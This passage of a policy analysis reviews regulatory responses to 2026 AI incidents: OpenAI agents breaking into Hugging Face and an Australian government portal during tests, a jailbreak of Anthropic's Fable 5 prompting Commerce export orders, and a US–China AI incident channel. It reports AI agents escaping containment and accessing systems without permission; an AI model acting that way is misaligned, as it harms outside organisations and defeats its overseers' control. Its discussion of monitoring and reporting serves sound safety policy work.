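Toner (2026), who once served on OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. If she is right, enforceable standards face a difficulty, because no company could guarantee compliance with a law that simply forbids agents to escape.

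A law could instead require precautions, such as cutting off internet access during dangerous tests, monitoring agents continuously and being able to stop them quickly. Inspectors could check for these whether or not an agent had ever escaped. Such rules would reduce the risk but not remove it, and regulators would have to update them as models improve.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who gave the keynote at the August event, wanted to add explicit containment guidelines to the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He thought the bill assumed good containment without spelling out what that involves.

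#### Reporting

Mehta's and Arnold's views are closest on reporting. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. At the August event, Arnold called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate (LawAI, 2026). He also wanted the government to be able to see how companies use models internally and to respond to incidents itself. The power to investigate is important because a company that writes its own report can leave out the most embarrassing facts.

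Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Incidents that stay within a company are much easier to hide, as Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research pointed out. He warned that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg," according to CNAS (2026), a national security think tank that quoted him on both points. A reporting rule that covers only harm to outsiders would miss many early warnings.

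During an internal test on June 18, an OpenAI agent looking for medicine spending figures broke into an Australian government statistics portal. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) recounts that OpenAI says it discovered this on August 11, 54 days later. The Australian government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Even a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's would not have helped during those 54 days, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep good records of what they do.

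#### Evaluation

Stronger evaluation requirements could make the problem worse unless companies improve containment first, or at least at the same time. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and more tests of dangerous skills would create more chances for an agent to escape.

Other groups focused on what happens inside the companies. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called the incident a "clear warning shot" and urged policymakers to regulate the internal use of models. CNAS also asked for better management of internal risks, more research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), and more capacity at CAISI. These proposals would cover a model months before a licensing office reviewed it.

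The panel also discussed who should be liable when an AI agent commits a crime, and whether companies should get a safe harbor, meaning legal protection if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbor could encourage companies to report incidents, but it could also leave a victim like Hugging Face without compensation. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only companies that had proper precautions in place and reported the incident promptly.

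#### Criticism and the government's response

Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson of the incident is not that AI went rogue, but that self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. The R Street Institute's *Containment Failure* (2026) likewise blamed the "panic response" on accounts that describe AI models as if they were people, and treated the incidents as a cybersecurity problem.

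This criticism weakens Mehta's proposals less than it might seem to, because Mehta's commentary also treats the labs' cybersecurity practices as part of the problem, and a company needs to secure its test environment regardless of why an agent leaves it. The criticism applies more strongly to rules that depend on guesses about a model's motives.

Federal agencies responded with more voluntary measures. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency listed ten practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The list gives companies a common starting point, but they can ignore it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argued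 that a new industry accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

### Slowing development

Another option is to slow the development of frontier models. The reading list in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* includes a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and an OpenAI announcement about pacing model development as cyber capabilities become critical. Listing them does not mean that Mehta or the panelists agree with them.

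In their June commentary, Mehta and Williams supported regulation even if it somewhat slowed progress, though slowing progress was not their goal. They cited the public support for regulation that Mehta had stressed in December, and they criticized the administration for putting competition with China and the concerns of a few executives first. They also wanted rules that leave room for US innovation. The commentary came before the Hugging Face incident, which gave supporters of a slowdown a stronger case.

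OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause briefly. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training resumed without live internet access, according to OpenAI (2026) in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

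Those pauses are only limited evidence for a general slowdown, because OpenAI chose them and its competitors did not have to stop. The usual objection to a longer slowdown is that China would catch up, which Brookings experts discuss in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). A pause to fix a particular fault can end when the company has fixed it, but a general slowdown would need some other test for when to resume, such as evidence that developers can reliably contain their most capable models. Someone outside the companies would have to judge whether they had met that test.

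## Export controls, China and international rules

The United States uses export controls on AI in two ways. Controls on chips limit how much computing power a rival can buy, which makes it harder to train large models and serve many users. Controls on access stop foreigners from using a model that a US company has already built. Chip controls don't stop a hacking group in China from using a US developer's model through an account, and a Chinese lab with enough chips can train its own model despite access controls. Access controls work faster and are easier to undo, because a company can close or reopen an account in minutes but can't take back chips it has shipped.

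Mehta co-wrote *The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*, a set of questions and answers that CSIS published in June 2026. His co-authors, Kate Koren and Kevin Kurland, work in CSIS's Economics Program. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recommended the piece in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* to readers who wanted to know how the restrictions came about and how the dispute might end.

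The order came a week after Mehta and Lauryn Williams urged the administration to consider actual regulation. It restricted two frontier models without any new law.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was the version for general use, and its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Officials then learned of a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press, a researcher at Amazon had found it, and Amazon's chief executive passed on the warning that it might be used for cyberattacks.

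According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States," including its foreign employees.

The legal tool was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a license for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter applied to every foreigner in the world. Just Security called that breadth unprecedented and expected Commerce to rely on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According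 to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter gave two legal grounds, the first of which was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies.

Cody (2026) explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter barred a French engineer working in Texas but not an American on holiday in Paris. A company that knows only a customer's location and credit card can't reliably tell the two apart.

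Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had addressed the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Addington (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* that Fable 5 was due back in public use the next day.

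### Whether the order was justified

The government had a reason to act quickly. If a jailbreak gave anyone with an account hacking abilities like those that had led Anthropic to restrict its earlier Mythos model, each extra day the model stayed online helped attackers. Commerce could send a letter within hours. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also blamed the company's conduct, saying Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by the way it handled the vulnerabilities. The official was anonymous and gave the government's side of the dispute.

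Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months. If so, the order did little to limit attackers. Cody similarly argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a jailbreak's danger depends on what the model can do once its safeguards are gone. The same jailbreak could do much more harm with Fable 5 than with an older model. To settle the question, someone would have to compare what the jailbroken models could do. Just Security pointed out that the government had not announced its reasons, which left outsiders unable to judge.

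Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. A criminal in Ohio could use the jailbreak as easily as one in Moscow, and a British hospital's security team would have lost a tool for finding weaknesses in the hospital's systems. The order dealt with American attackers only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem.

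The legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. The user receives text, not the model itself, which suggests that nothing has been exported. But if the reply is a working cyberattack, the user has received much of what the controls are meant to keep from foreign rivals. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of AI. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear.

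Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, who expected users to conclude that the government might also cut off future models from OpenAI and Google. A business that relies on one model would then want a second supplier, which for a foreign business might be Chinese.

Reinsch saw this as an old problem that had already come up with night vision equipment, satellites, encryption and semiconductors. If the United States controls exports too little, rivals get technology with military uses. If it controls them too much, US companies lose sales that pay for their next products, and foreign buyers turn to alternatives that may be worse at first but improve. An interruption of 18 days is too short to show whether customers left Anthropic, but the risk of losing them grows if such orders become common.

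Reinsch also thought Anthropic would most likely add defenses and testing until the government was satisfied, which is roughly what happened. He warned that no such fix is permanent, which is a reason for the continuing oversight after release that Mehta had called for in May.

The episode also strengthens Mehta's case for regulation. Just Security argued that Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to use unless the government considers broader AI safety rules. A statute could apply to both Americans and foreigners and require other agencies to review such decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

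### The "supply chain risk" label

In February, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that can keep a supplier out of military contracts. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling out the company again with the export order, since other developers had received no such letter.

The limits on GPT-5.6 count partly against this theory, since they show that the government was concerned about powerful models from more than one company. But the government gave Anthropic an order and only made a request to OpenAI, which the earlier quarrel may help explain.

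A judge later ruled that the Pentagon could not give Anthropic the label. Mehta discussed the ruling on NPR on August 28, according to CSIS, but the interview's headline describes only the judge's decision and doesn't show whether he agreed with it. The ruling did not settle whether Commerce may control access to a model, because the Pentagon and Commerce used different powers.

### Nvidia's H200 chips

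Mehta does not appear to have published a position on whether Nvidia should sell its H200 processor to China, the main recent dispute about chips. His emphasis on public trust and wide adoption of AI is compatible with either side, and the views of his predecessor, Gregory Allen, are not evidence of Mehta's.

Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The US had earlier tried a compromise, allowing sales of the less powerful H20, but China balked, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. Supporters of the export controls say they slowed China down and gave US companies a head start in world markets. Despite the controls, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba built world-class models, and Huawei made rapid progress on its own chips. Chinese developers might have advanced faster with better hardware, so their progress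 doesn't prove that the controls failed.

The number of chips at stake is large. The export rule caps sales to China at half of what US customers buy, which IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates would allow about 890,000 chips. Suppose one Chinese company got a tenth of them and each performed 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. The company could train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month:

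10²⁶ ÷ (89,000 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 2.8 million seconds, or 33 days

IAPS concludes that the sales would seriously boost China's most advanced AI. It adds that some of the benefit would reach military users who are barred from buying the chips, because nobody can feasibly check who uses them or for what. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the decision as further evidence that the administration was becoming more dovish toward China.

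These estimates assume that China buys the chips, and it has been slow to do so. Nvidia had sold no H200s there by February 24, 2026, according to a Commerce official cited in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the US had reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies as buyers. An expert at the Atlantic Council still doubted that the sales would go through, because Beijing wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips even if they are less capable. China's industrial policy may therefore limit the sales more than the US cap does.

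### International rules before the September summit

Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in 2026, in Beijing in May and at the White House in September. On May 11, the *Los Angeles Times* cited Mehta and other experts in an article about how fear of an AI breakthrough was pushing the United States and China to talk.

The Beijing meeting did little to satisfy that concern. Trade dominated the headlines. In a CSIS analysis of what went unsaid there, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi found little progress on AI, cyber operations or export controls, according to the summary in CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). Mehta was not an author of the analysis.

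Christopher Collins and Mehta published their report on the state of AI global governance on September 21, three days before the White House summit. Its full title links the subject to what the summit could achieve. There was little reason to expect a treaty that year. China was building support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it promoted in Shanghai that summer, according to Brookings. The UN had its own AI forum, the EU had postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and the Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On their October 1 podcast, Mehta and Nicole Errera discussed Trump's rejection of global governance at the UN General Assembly.

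Because the two governments backed different institutions, a narrow bilateral deal was more realistic than a common set of rules. Incidents are a natural subject for such a deal. Mehta wants developers to report containment breaches, and governments could usefully share such reports with each other too. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation, and neither side would have to accept limits on its own models. Agreement on chips is much harder because the controls are meant to hold China back.

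### What the September summit produced

The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) adds that the meeting launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved. Analysts told CBS News that the steps mattered because working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though there had been no major breakthrough.

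The result is mixed evidence for Mehta's argument that the United States needs domestic legislation to be credible abroad. Washington reached an agreement with its main rival without any federal AI law. But a channel for messages requires little of either country, while an agreement on testing or restricting models would require each side to believe that the other could make its companies comply.

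How well the channel works also depends on domestic law. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and no federal law requires developers to report them. If the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian portal had broken into a Chinese one, Beijing might have discovered the intrusion first and called Washington, and US officials would have had no information to share. A federal duty to monitor agents and report incidents would make this less likely.

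The details of the channel were still under discussion two months later. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) announced an event on November 23 about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the emergency channel. The channel will be useful in a crisis only if both countries name officials who can reach the AI companies at any hour and agree on which incidents call for a warning.
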